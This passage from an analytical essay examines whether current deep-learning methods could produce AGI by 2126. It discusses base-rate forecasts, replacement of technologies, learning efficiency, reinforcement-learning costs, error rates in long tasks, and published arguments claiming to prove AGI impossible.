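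Harder steps would lower the result. Three unsolved achievements with a k of 300 each would have a joint chance of about 1% by 2126. But Davidson chose 300 for AGI as a whole, and if he split AGI into three parts he would use about 60 for each, which brings the joint chance back to 8%. Getting 1% therefore requires assuming three separate problems, each as hard as Davidson took all of AGI to be.

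The method also leaves out evidence from AI systems themselves, including what transformers can and cannot do. Davidson intended this, and he offers his numbers as a starting point to which others can add such evidence. Some of it mainly lowers the near-term figures. When he assumes that AGI will not arrive before 2025, his estimate for 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6%. Assuming that AGI will not arrive in the next ten years has much less effect on a forecast for 2126, since ninety years remain.

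### Who has to prove what?

Many people feel that AGI this century is such a wild claim that it needs extraordinary evidence. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, says he first had the same reaction. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he tries to work out what could justify that reaction. He suggests that a claim seems too wild when some simple way of looking at it makes it very improbable. For example, the claim that a given start-up will be the next Google seems wild because hardly any of the vast number of start-ups become Googles.

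Karnofsky then looks for a comparable argument against AI that could automate scientific research, which he expects by 2100 with a probability of about two thirds. One candidate is that the world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, and such AI might make it grow far faster. He replies that growth sped up over most of human history, and that extending this longer trend gives explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, though he doesn't put much weight on that projection. The same evidence is also consistent with stagnation, so it answers the objection but gives little support for expecting AGI.

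Davidson's 20% by 2100 serves the same purpose. In an email published on Marginal Revolution as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), Karnofsky described such estimates as a rebuttal to the idea of a "giant burden of proof". He added that there were almost no specific arguments for a date after 2100. That was a little too dismissive, but most sceptical arguments do concern language models or deep learning and leave other routes to AGI open.

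These sources call for some caution because three of Karnofsky's four lines of argument rely on reports from the organisation he helped to run. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky’s AI timelines*, an outside check, found his probabilities reasonable given the reports he cites, but this does not establish that the reports are right. People who expected AGI sooner have also criticised the organisation. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* complains that as late as 2020 the organisation's thinking centred on a median thirty years away.

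Expressing the estimate as odds shows how much evidence is needed to change it. The result at k = 300 is a 21% chance of AGI by 2126, or odds of about 0.27 to 1. To lower that to 1%, a sceptic needs evidence about 27 times as likely if AGI does not arrive by then as if it does. Lowering it to 0.1% requires a factor of about 270. To raise it to 90%, an enthusiast needs evidence about 33 times as likely if AGI arrives as if it does not. The burdens for 1% and 90% are therefore nearly equal, and neither side can win by pointing out that the other has not proved its case. A different k would change these burdens, and someone who starts from k = 3,000 is already most of the way to 1%.

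These estimates are for AGI by any route. If the probability of AGI is 21%, and current technology accounts for just under 5% of that probability, the estimate for AGI from current technology is 1%. A sceptic about transformers can therefore accept Davidson's central estimate, provided there is a good reason to think that another technology will produce AGI first.

### Replacement

Technologies give way to better ones, often long before anyone finds out what the old ones could have done. Suppose that in each year current technology has a chance h of reaching AGI and a chance r of being superseded, and otherwise carries on. Only one of these events can come first, and AGI comes first with a probability of

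h/(h + r)

If h is 1% and r is 10%, this is about 9%. If h is 0.1% with the same r, it is about 1%. Within a limited period the chance is slightly lower, because the period may end before either event happens. The table gives the chance over a hundred years.

| Yearly chance of AGI (h) | No replacement | r = 2% | r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 32% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 4% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

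This is the strongest argument for a very low estimate that doesn't assume AGI is impossible. If h is 0.1% a year, transformers would have almost a 10% chance of leading to AGI over a century of undisturbed work, but the estimate falls to about 1% because that work is unlikely to continue for a century.

The chance of replacement also means that some reasoning the long horizon seemed to rule out still applies. A technology with a 10% yearly chance of being superseded lasts about ten years on average, so its chance of ever reaching AGI is roughly its chance over the next decade. A well-founded estimate for the next ten years can then be used, nearly unchanged, for the century. If applied to transformers, Bouchard's 0.02% over nine years would stay at about 0.02% over the century.

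Nine years after its introduction, the transformer is still the standard design. A technology with a 10% yearly chance of being superseded would last that long about 39% of the time, and one with a 2% chance about 83% of the time, so the transformer's survival is mild evidence for a lower r. Similarly, under Davidson's formula, a first-year replacement chance of 1 in 10 falls to 1 in 19, or about 5%, after nine years without replacement. With r at 5% and h at 0.1%, the chance of AGI through transformers is about 2%.

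The two rates are also connected. If transformers are close to AGI, h is high and developers have little reason to abandon them, so r is low. If transformers have stopped progressing towards it, h is tiny and r is high. Averaging each rate before calculating the chance of AGI ignores this connection. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that h is 1% and r is 2%, or that h is 0.01% and r is 18%. The average rates are about 0.5% and 10%, which imply a 5% chance of AGI. But the first case gives 32% over the century and the second less than 0.1%, so the forecaster's overall estimate should be 16%. To get below 1%, this forecaster would have to give the favourable case a probability of less than 3%. Replacement makes a low estimate easier to reach, but the forecaster still needs to be confident that transformers are not already on a promising path.

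The estimate also depends on what counts as a replacement. A successor of the kind LeCun or Chollet favours would replace current technology in the narrow sense, but probably not in the broad one. Suppose the transformer has a 10% yearly chance of being superseded, but only one successor in five falls outside deep learning. Current technology in the broad sense then has a 2% yearly chance of being superseded. Using 2% instead of 10% raises the chance of AGI from 9% to 32% if h is 1%, and from 1% to 4% if h is 0.1%.

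Even those figures are probably too low for the broad sense, because they keep h the same after each change of design. Developers usually adopt a new design because it does something the old one could not. If AGI needs that ability, each such replacement raises h, and frequent turnover within deep learning becomes a reason to expect deep learning to produce AGI.

A sceptic can answer that the next important change will abandon deep learning altogether, as the AAAI respondents who favoured symbolic techniques may have expected, but the rate at which designs replace one another doesn't support this prediction about what the successor will be. The argument needs much less for the narrow sense of "current technology". Read strictly, that sense excludes even a transformer with a new kind of memory, so r is very high and an estimate of 1% is easy to defend. That estimate is compatible with AGI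 arriving in 2040 from a transformer of that kind.

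## Do limits on learning and scaling support an estimate near zero?

Sceptics about language models mostly argue from the weaknesses of AI systems, which Davidson's method leaves out. Their main objections are that neural networks need too much experience to learn, that further training costs too much, that some essential abilities are missing, and that small errors ruin long tasks. All four objections had solid evidence in 2025, though some have weakened since.

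### Sixty thousand years of practice

AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind program, plays the strategy game StarCraft II about as well as the best people. It first learned to imitate a large collection of human games, then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. For comparison, Bouchard imagines a professional who reaches that standard at 35 after playing sixteen hours a day since birth, or about 23 years of play. That is far more practice than real professionals need, but AlphaStar's self-play alone was more than 2,500 times as long.

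If a system needs thousands of times more examples than a person, that matters most where records are scarce. Hardly anyone records psychotherapy sessions or private negotiations, and some factory tools appear in no video. The system may never get enough examples in these areas.

AlphaStar is a poor stand-in for a language model, however, because it had no knowledge outside StarCraft. A person who takes up the game already knows what an army is and can read a guide. A language model also brings a great deal of knowledge to a new task, and it can learn from a few examples in its prompt. If a user invents a way of writing dates and shows the model three examples, it will usually write the fourth correctly. Its weights do not change, but the attention operation lets the examples influence what comes next. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than the median person to work out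 an unfamiliar game, which shows that this kind of learning can be very quick.

The reply answers only part of the objection. A model acquires its background knowledge from far more text than anyone could read. Learning a small game is also much easier than learning a profession, and nobody has shown that examples in a prompt can replace the years a surgeon or a diplomat spends learning on the job. But developers can copy a trained network as often as they like, so an enormous amount of practice may be acceptable if they only have to provide it once. If AGI is defined by the work a system can do, slow learning rules it out only if it prevents the system from doing important work.

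The deadline also makes a large difference. Closing a 2,600-fold gap would take a little over eleven doublings of learning efficiency. Researchers would have to double efficiency every ten or eleven months to close the gap within ten years, but only about every nine years to close it within a hundred. Bouchard accepts that efficiency has been improving and argues only that it will not catch up within a decade.

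To measure how quickly training improves, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times more computationally efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44 times in six years, or a doubling every thirteen months. Bouchard's comparison concerns the number of examples needed, which a method can leave unchanged while saving computation. Patel and Han also acknowledge that the gains may shrink in larger models.

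If better data has driven most of the progress, as Patel and Han's result suggests, a shortage of new text could stop it, because developers can gain only so much by filtering the same internet again. Developers now also train on text written by models. Patel and Han did not test how well this works, but say they have no active reason to think the gains are limited. The supply of data is a real uncertainty for the next few years, but it is hard to base a forecast for a century on it, because people and machines will keep producing new material.

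### What another jump would cost

A language model first learns to predict text, in a long stage called pretraining. In reinforcement learning, as currently used, the model then attempts problems, and training adjusts its weights to favour whatever led to correct answers. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) worked out in three steps how much more reinforcement learning it would take to match the jump from one early GPT model to the next.

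- On OpenAI's charts for o1, an early reasoning model, 100 times more computation while answering raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning only raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times more, which is twice as many factors of ten.
- Each jump from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more computation in pretraining. Earlier estimates suggest that a model needs about 1,000 times more computation while answering to get the same benefit.
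- Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as that, so 1,000 becomes 1,000,000.

Developers had already increased the computation used for reinforcement learning about a million-fold. They could afford this because they started from almost nothing, and Ord estimates that it at most doubled the total cost of training. But by July 2025, xAI was using about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining in its model Grok 4, so another million-fold increase would multiply nearly the whole cost of training by a million. xAI trained Grok 4 in a data centre with 200,000 chips. The increase would require a million data centres of that size and five years' worth of the world's electricity. Bouchard adds that a further million-fold increase after that would take a trillion data centres, more than 100 for every person on Earth.

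Ord's inputs are rough. OpenAI had removed the numbers from one axis of the o1 charts, and the slope comes mostly from one kind of test, although later results for o3 fit it well. But even if his estimate is a thousand times too high, one jump would still take a thousand Grok-sized data centres, which is an absurd number. He makes a very strong case that nobody will get far just by doing more reinforcement learning with the methods of 2025.

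Bouchard goes further and treats the cost as evidence that AGI by 2032 is close to physically impossible. This follows only if AGI needs such a jump and no cheaper method can achieve it. David Mathers, a forecaster, replied to Bouchard that nobody knows how much computation AGI would take, with either today's techniques or those of 2029.

The assumption that efficiency stands still is also much harder to defend over a century. Ord's millionfold jump is about twenty doublings. If better chips and training methods together doubled what a developer could do with the same money every five years, the jump would cost as much in 2126 as Grok 4's training did in 2025. If they doubled it every two years, the cost would fall to that level in the 2060s. A sceptic can answer that efficiency gains depend partly on scale. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software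 intelligence explosion?* that many improvements in method bring little benefit in small training runs and much more in large ones. If computing power stopped growing, some of the improvement in methods would slow too.

Models have continued to improve since Ord wrote. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index. The best score rose from 150 in October 2025, for GPT-5 Pro, to 162 in June 2026, for Claude Fable 5. This 12-point rise is nearly as large as the 13-point gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in 2023. It does not refute Ord's calculation, because he had allowed for one more affordable increase in reinforcement learning. But part of the rise seems to have come from a source he had dismissed.

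### Pretraining resumes

Ord wrote that scaling up pretraining had stalled, and OpenAI's figures later suggested that he was largely right about OpenAI. Pachocki (2026) published the company's record of how well its models predict text before any reinforcement learning in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The score barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but it then began to improve quickly.

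The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that it is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. Lower scores are better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token.

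METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, fitted trend lines to 13 of the models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times faster. The improvement from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate, but takes about one year at the new rate.

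It is less clear how long this can last. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) thinks OpenAI was catching up. On this account, the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power within a few months. A company can only do that once. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how it was measured. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of text for the test. That text also came from OpenAI's own code, so the curve may not describe prediction in general.

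Broader measures of ability show no comparable break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a METR research note suggests that this is because models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

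Raschka would like to see the same curve plotted against the computation used in training. That would help a great deal, because a curve over time can't separate the effect of better methods from that of more spending on training. Limits on money and electricity will eventually stop the improvement if OpenAI achieved most of it through bigger training runs, but they matter less if most of it came from better methods. Either way, the data undermine the claim that developers had run out of ways to improve language models by late 2025. But the data cover less than a year of faster progress, far too little to establish a trend for the 2030s.

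### Learning on the job, from video and from surprises

People get better at a new job over months, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed after release. In late 2026, the usual remedy is to store notes or saved reasoning outside the weights for the model to read later. Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with saved reasoning, which shows how much this can help. Notes work well for facts and rules but may work badly for skills that people cannot put into words, such as judging when a patient is holding something back.

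Letting the weights change after release would not satisfy Bouchard either, because a system that learned as slowly as AlphaStar would still fall behind. Some top players suspect that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because the same few Grandmasters kept playing it and worked out its habits. This is only a conjecture, but learning after deployment is most useful when it is also fast. Developers are working on this problem, usually called continual learning. Yann Dubois, who works on post-training at OpenAI, discussed it in an interview (The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*).

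Learning from video has advanced less visibly. Bouchard argues that models cannot learn from video in anything like the way they do from text, and that more data or computation will not help. LeCun's V-JEPA 2 is one attempt, and a follow-up called LeWorldModel learns from raw pixels in robotics tasks, according to the newsletter *OpenAI Closes $122B Round at $852B Valuation*. Neither has influenced the field as much as large language models have, so Bouchard's objection is still fairly strong. It is weaker if AGI only has to do cognitive work, since people blind from birth do nearly all kinds of cognitive work. Success with either approach would also count in favour of current technology, broadly defined.

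The ability to cope with change is the hardest of the three to measure. Bouchard says that skilled people can adjust when an opponent or a customer does something new, and that fixed tests never check for this. The unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 check for it in a small way. Results from less tidy settings are mixed. METR reported in its research *Notes* in March 2026 that when code changes by recent AI agents (models that can use tools and take many steps on their own) pass automatic tests, project maintainers would still reject about half of them. Agents have improved since then, but the finding shows how far a test score can overstate usefulness.

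Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that one of its four measures showed no acceleration when reasoning models arrived, which is another hint of narrowness. On that test, models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Sceptics would predict this pattern, in which abilities improve fastest where developers train them directly.

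Bouchard's strongest examples, however, are now out of date. In November 2025 the essay asked why no language model had produced a single correct and novel idea in any academic field, but AI made mathematical discoveries in 2026. The essay also argued that research changes too much for a system that adapts poorly. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads a METR investigation of Anthropic as showing that AI has probably already doubled the company's pace of progress. The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist doubts that AI's help is the cause, and suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that Anthropic merely got the same one-off boost from reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. They disagree about how much AI speeds up research, and even nostalgebraist's explanation leaves room for AI to contribute.

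### Errors in long tasks

LeCun has argued that language models are bound to go wrong in long pieces of work because they produce one token after another. Suppose each step has a chance e of a mistake that takes the model off every path to a correct answer. If it never finds its way back, the chance of getting through n steps is

(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 0.1% and 10,000 steps, the model's chance of success is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.0045% (one in 22,000). Cutting the error rate to 0.01% would raise that chance only to 37%.

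The formula assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every step and impossible to undo. People would fail at long projects too if all this were true of them. A programmer makes many mistakes in a month, runs the program, sees that it crashes and repairs it. If a system catches and corrects a share c of its errors, only the remainder counts, and the chance of success becomes

(1 − e(1 − c))^n

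| Share of errors corrected | Chance of completing 10,000 steps (e = 0.1%) |
|---|---|
| none | 0.005% |
| 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

Starting again after a failure can work nearly as well. Suppose the 10,000 steps are divided into 100 stages of 100 steps each. The system completes a stage without error about 90% of the time. If a reliable test follows each stage and the system can try each stage up to three times, it has about a 92% chance of completing all 100, with only about 10% more work on average.

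Both calculations require a way to notice errors. Software has tests and mathematics has proof checkers, but a business strategy may look sensible for years before it fails. A model that misinterprets a problem may also repeat the mistake on later attempts. LeCun's argument therefore still applies in a weaker form, to errors that systems fail to catch, and people can measure the rate of those errors.

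METR measures it indirectly through time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, gives 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. METR first found that horizons doubled every seven months. For models from 2024 and 2025, the doubling time was about three and a half months, according to *METR Time Horizons*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 abilities of this kind were still rising rapidly and had become harder to measure.

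If each step in the formula is one minute of a person's work, Opus 4.5's horizon of 290 minutes implies an uncorrected error rate of about 0.24% a minute. The chance of completing 10,000 minutes of work, about a month in a full-time job, is then around 1 in 24 billion. But each doubling of the horizon halves the error rate, and after about five doublings the chance of completing a month-long task reaches 50%. That takes eighteen months at the faster pace and three years at the slower one. If the trend holds, an argument that now gives odds of billions to one against completing a month's work can therefore stop applying within a few years.

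OpenAI's internal figures support the same conclusion. Its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in March 2026 and 46% in October, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). Under the formula, the rate of uncorrected errors fell by almost half in those seven months.

Two re-analyses of METR's data help show how far to trust these numbers. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. A constant error rate per minute would make the longer tasks much more difficult, so LeCun's formula fits badly in that range. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with task length, so a tenfold increase in the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was a smaller achievement than one from 30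 minutes to 5 hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size would shift the date of a month-long horizon by four to eight months, which is negligible over a century.

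The tasks are a bigger limitation than the statistics. Most of them involve software, with clear instructions and a result a computer can check. They provide good evidence that errors don't inevitably accumulate, but much weaker evidence about jobs where nobody can judge the work until much later.

### From the next decade to the next century

If developers only enlarged the language models of 2025 and trained them for longer, these arguments would make AGI within ten years look unlikely, at least under a definition that requires learning a new job as a person does. Reinforcement learning would become too expensive, some kinds of data would remain scarce, and the models would still forget what they had not written down. The probability is a matter of judgement, because pretraining has improved faster than most sceptics expected. Developers are also changing their methods, so even a correct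 forecast about scaling alone leaves out much of what they will do.

An estimate for the next century depends on what deep learning may become, and the arguments are weak evidence about that. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% chance that deep learning leads to AGI by 2126, and then learns about all the weaknesses described above. Such weaknesses are certain if deep learning will never lead to AGI, but its systems should still have conspicuous weaknesses in 2026 even if it gets there in 2080. If today's weaknesses would appear in 80% of the futures where deep learning succeeds, they are only 1.25 times as likely in the futures where it fails, and the estimate falls from 20% to about 17%.

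To get from 20% to 1%, the forecaster would need to think that only about 4% of the futures in which deep learning leads to AGI within the century would still show these weaknesses in 2026. It is plausible that the weaknesses would already be gone if AGI were to arrive by 2028, but hardly plausible if it were to take until 2080 or 2110.

An estimate near zero also needs the premise that nobody will find a way round these weaknesses within deep learning in a hundred years, or that researchers will abandon deep learning before anyone does. Bouchard does not claim the first, and allows that new fundamental ideas within deep learning could one day fix its failure to generalise. A mathematical proof that no such idea exists would establish the premise. Decades of serious work without any progress on an essential ability would also support it, though less strongly. Of the abilities discussed here,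 learning from video is probably the best candidate, but even Bouchard expects researchers to solve it eventually.

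## Has anyone proved that current methods cannot produce AGI?

Nobody has proved it, though several people have published arguments that they present as proofs or as nearly conclusive. A proof would be the best reason for an estimate near zero, because the only remaining doubt would be whether it contained an unnoticed mistake. Besides being valid, the proof would need definitions that fit the AI systems people build. It would also have to rule out systems that are merely good enough, since a machine could do nearly all cognitive work while making many errors and thinking nothing like a person.

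### A theorem about learning from people

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) is the most ambitious attempt. It claims to prove that creating human-level AI by learning from data is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as n³. For an input of size 100, n³ is a million steps, while 2^n, a typical intractable rate, is about 10^30.

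They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. A situation is a string of n zeros and ones, and a behaviour is another such string. The engineer can collect error-free examples of what people do in different situations, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that does slightly better than guessing:

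P(A(s) is something a person might do in situation s) ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here |B| is the number of possible behaviours and |B_s| is the number a person might show in situation s, so the fraction is the score expected from random guessing. The margin ε(n) can shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. With two possible behaviours, only one of which a person would show, guessing scores 50%. If n is 100 and d is 2, a program passes with 50.01%. The learning method may also fail on most attempts, provided its chance of success doesn't shrink too fast as n grows.

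This low standard is a strength of the theorem. If the theorem applied to human behaviour, it would rule out even very poor imitations, so arguing that AGI only has to be roughly human would not refute it.

The proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. The solver receives pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. Either some short, fast program predicts y from x every time, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the solver must work out which. Encryption helps explain why this is hard. If y is one bit of an encrypted version of x, a short program that contains the secret key predicts it perfectly, but the bits look random to anyone without the key.

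Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could run it on the puzzle's pairs, treating x as the situation and y as the behaviour, and test the resulting program on fresh pairs. They would repeat this many times and keep the best program. If it beat chance, they would answer "perfect" to the puzzle, and otherwise "chance". This would solve an intractable puzzle quickly, so the method cannot exist.

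Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They say the same about single abilities such as language and perception. They call today's impressive systems "decoys" and expect strict enough tests to expose them as such.

### The missing step

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof where it replaces human behaviour with the puzzle's pairs. Dr Ingenia's method only had to learn from examples of what people do, but the proof needs a method that can learn from any pairs a computer can generate quickly, including encrypted ones. A method could easily learn human behaviour but fail on encrypted pairs, and then it would not help solve the puzzle. Van Rooij and colleagues proved only that no fast method can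 learn everything, which computer scientists had known since the 1980s.

Sudoku shows the same difference. No known method efficiently solves every sudoku as the grid grows, but people routinely solve the ones in newspapers. Human behaviour also has a lot of structure that a learner can exploit. For example, chess players follow the rules of chess. Natural images have such structure too, with regular patterns at every scale.

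Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, also shows that the proof would rule out learning tasks that neural networks have already mastered. Every step still applies if "human behaviour" is replaced with "labels for photographs", so the proof would make it intractable to learn to recognise the images in ImageNet, a standard collection. Neural networks learned to do this in 2012. The same steps would even make it intractable to learn whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

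One possible repair uses the fact that people can carry out algorithms with pen and paper. If they can carry out any algorithm, their behaviour includes cases that no fast method could learn. Guerzhoy replies that learning may be much easier if the data include the intermediate steps. Leaving them out can make the task unnatural, like predicting the output of someone who is using a secret code. A repaired proof would also need to define human-like behaviour precisely and allow for learning methods whose built-in assumptions happen to suit that behaviour. Guerzhoy says that nobody has such a proof, but doesn't claim that one is impossible.

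His reply came out in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had also published the original paper. Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have answered it in print.

The rebuttal is convincing, and current language models give a further reason to doubt that the theorem applies to people. Writing is one kind of human behaviour, and language models can predict the next token of a human author's text. A random choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would be right 0.001% of the time, and language models do thousands of times better. Strictly, this doesn't refute the theorem, which is about how quickly learning gets harder as situations become more complex. But because the theorem is only about that growth, it doesn't establish how complex situations must be before learning becomes impractical, and that level could be far beyond anything people deal with.

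A weaker conclusion of van Rooij and colleagues survives, namely that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable. Guerzhoy agrees with them about this.

*Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) discusses a close parallel in mathematics, the argument that finding proofs is provably hard. The argument is hard to fault as a claim about the general problem, which has infinitely many cases. Yet in 1996 a computer program settled the Robbins problem, an algebra question from the 1930s, and AI systems made mathematical discoveries in 2026. Human mathematicians have also been finding proofs for more than two thousand years, although the general problem is just as hard for them.

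### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Some theorems are specifically about transformers. Suppose someone describes a long series of shuffles of five cups in a row. A person would follow the cups one shuffle at a time, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of sequential operations before producing its next token.

The computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this precise in 2023. They proved that a simple kind of circuit, called a constant-depth threshold circuit, can compute anything a transformer can compute in one pass. Such a circuit can be very wide, and its components can compute majority votes, but the number of steps from input to output stays the same however long the input is. If a widely believed conjecture is true, no circuit of this kind can track the five cups through arbitrarily long series, so a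 transformer can't do it in one pass either.

The proof is sound, but the limit may be mild in practice. A model can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand shuffles take about ten rounds and a million take about twenty, so a deep model could handle a very long series. The limit is more serious for tasks that have no known shortcut of this kind, such as working out what an arbitrary computer program will do.

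It largely disappears when the model writes out intermediate steps. If it writes down the order of the cups after each shuffle, it can read the latest order and apply the next shuffle, so the number of consecutive operations grows with the length of the answer. In later work, Merrill and Sabharwal showed how much this adds:

| Intermediate steps, for an input of length n | What the transformer can compute |
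|---|---|
| none | only what constant-depth threshold circuits can |
| about log n | slightly more |
| about n | any task that needs only a fixed amount of memory, including the five cups |
| up to a fixed power of n | every tractable yes-or-no problem |

The last row covers essentially every problem that computer scientists consider practical to solve on an ordinary computer. Current models write long chains of reasoning before they answer hard questions, so the one-pass theorem describes a way of using transformers that developers have mostly abandoned for those questions. The theorem also concerns exact answers for inputs of every length, so a model could fail to meet that standard and still be right in nearly every case people care about.

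Enthusiasts should also be careful with these results, which establish only that suitable weights exist for an idealised transformer with enough room to write out all its intermediate steps. They don't show whether training would find those weights.

### Human intelligence as a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend the much broader claim that no machine will ever achieve AGI. They argue that computers run algorithms, and that algorithms implement mathematical models. Human intelligence comes from a complex system (a person in a changing natural and social environment), and mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes. They conclude that no computer can reproduce what these systems do.

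The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one history for long enough gives the same averages as looking across all possible histories. Landgrebe and Smith borrow the example of a non-ergodic gamble that multiplies a player's wealth each round by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average across players grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5% a round, because a gain and a loss together multiply wealth by 0.9. After 100 rounds, the average is over 130 times the starting amount, while the typical player has lost more than 99%.

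Machine learning relies on a similar link between past and future. Developers choose a model that makes few errors on its training data, but this guarantees few errors in use only if the new cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing cases from outside that distribution, and that the guarantee therefore never holds.

They are right about the guarantee, but a system may still work without it. People also meet situations unlike any in their past with no mathematical guarantee that they will cope, and they usually do well enough. The gamble also shows that a non-ergodic process can be very easy to model. Landgrebe and Smith accept this but say that real complex systems are different. Their argument then depends on that difference, which non-ergodicity alone doesn't establish.

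Landgrebe and Smith's strongest replies are to the claim that a computer could simulate a brain. This claim relies on the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, according to which a universal quantum computer can simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith point out that the principle is a conjecture. Even if it is true, a simulation would need the starting state of about 10^26 interacting particles, which nobody can measure. That is a good objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but it has little force against language models. Their developers have never tried to copy a brain this way, and a machine can do mental work without modelling neurons, as a pocket calculator does with arithmetic.

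Landgrebe and Smith's claim is also about complete models. They grant that language models are workable partial models of language, and that programmers find them very effective if someone reviews the output carefully. In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow attributes part of such models' success to their use of probabilities to handle complexity, much as weather forecasters give a 70% chance of rain without tracking every molecule of air. If AGI means doing nearly all cognitive work, a partial model might be enough, and Landgrebe and Smith would need a separate argument to rule that out.

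Landgrebe and Smith also attack the test results that enthusiasts cite. In February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 programming problems that one of its strong models had repeatedly failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several developers could also recite some of the reference solutions, which suggests they had seen those solutions in training. That would make scores too high, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct programs, which would make scores too low. Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad tests cannot prove AGI impossible.

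Their one testable prediction is that machines will fail on material absent from their training. Astra's success on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is only weak evidence against this, because the games are so orderly.

*Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (Bui, 2025) argues more narrowly that neural networks cannot produce AGI at any scale because they are static and cannot reorganise themselves. The argument is conceptual and does not include a theorem. It describes a network with fixed weights fairly well, but developers could let a network change after release while still using deep learning.

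### Symbols and the rules of Python

The oldest of these arguments, made by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn in 1988, is that thinking requires symbols that keep their identity from one step to the next. "A" follows from "A and B", whatever the letters mean, because the A in the conclusion is the same symbol as the A in the premise. Similarly, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A network that only associates patterns might be able to represent one thought but not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network could contain a symbol system, but they thought it would then be only a new way to implement the existing theory that thinking is symbol manipulation.

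Veres applied this argument to models that write code. He gave GPT-3 an inference of the form "if A and B, then A", in which A was that the moon is made of green cheese. The model rejected the inference, apparently because A is false. Yet models of that period almost never made syntax errors in Python, so Veres concluded that they were imitating Python's explicit rules without having them.
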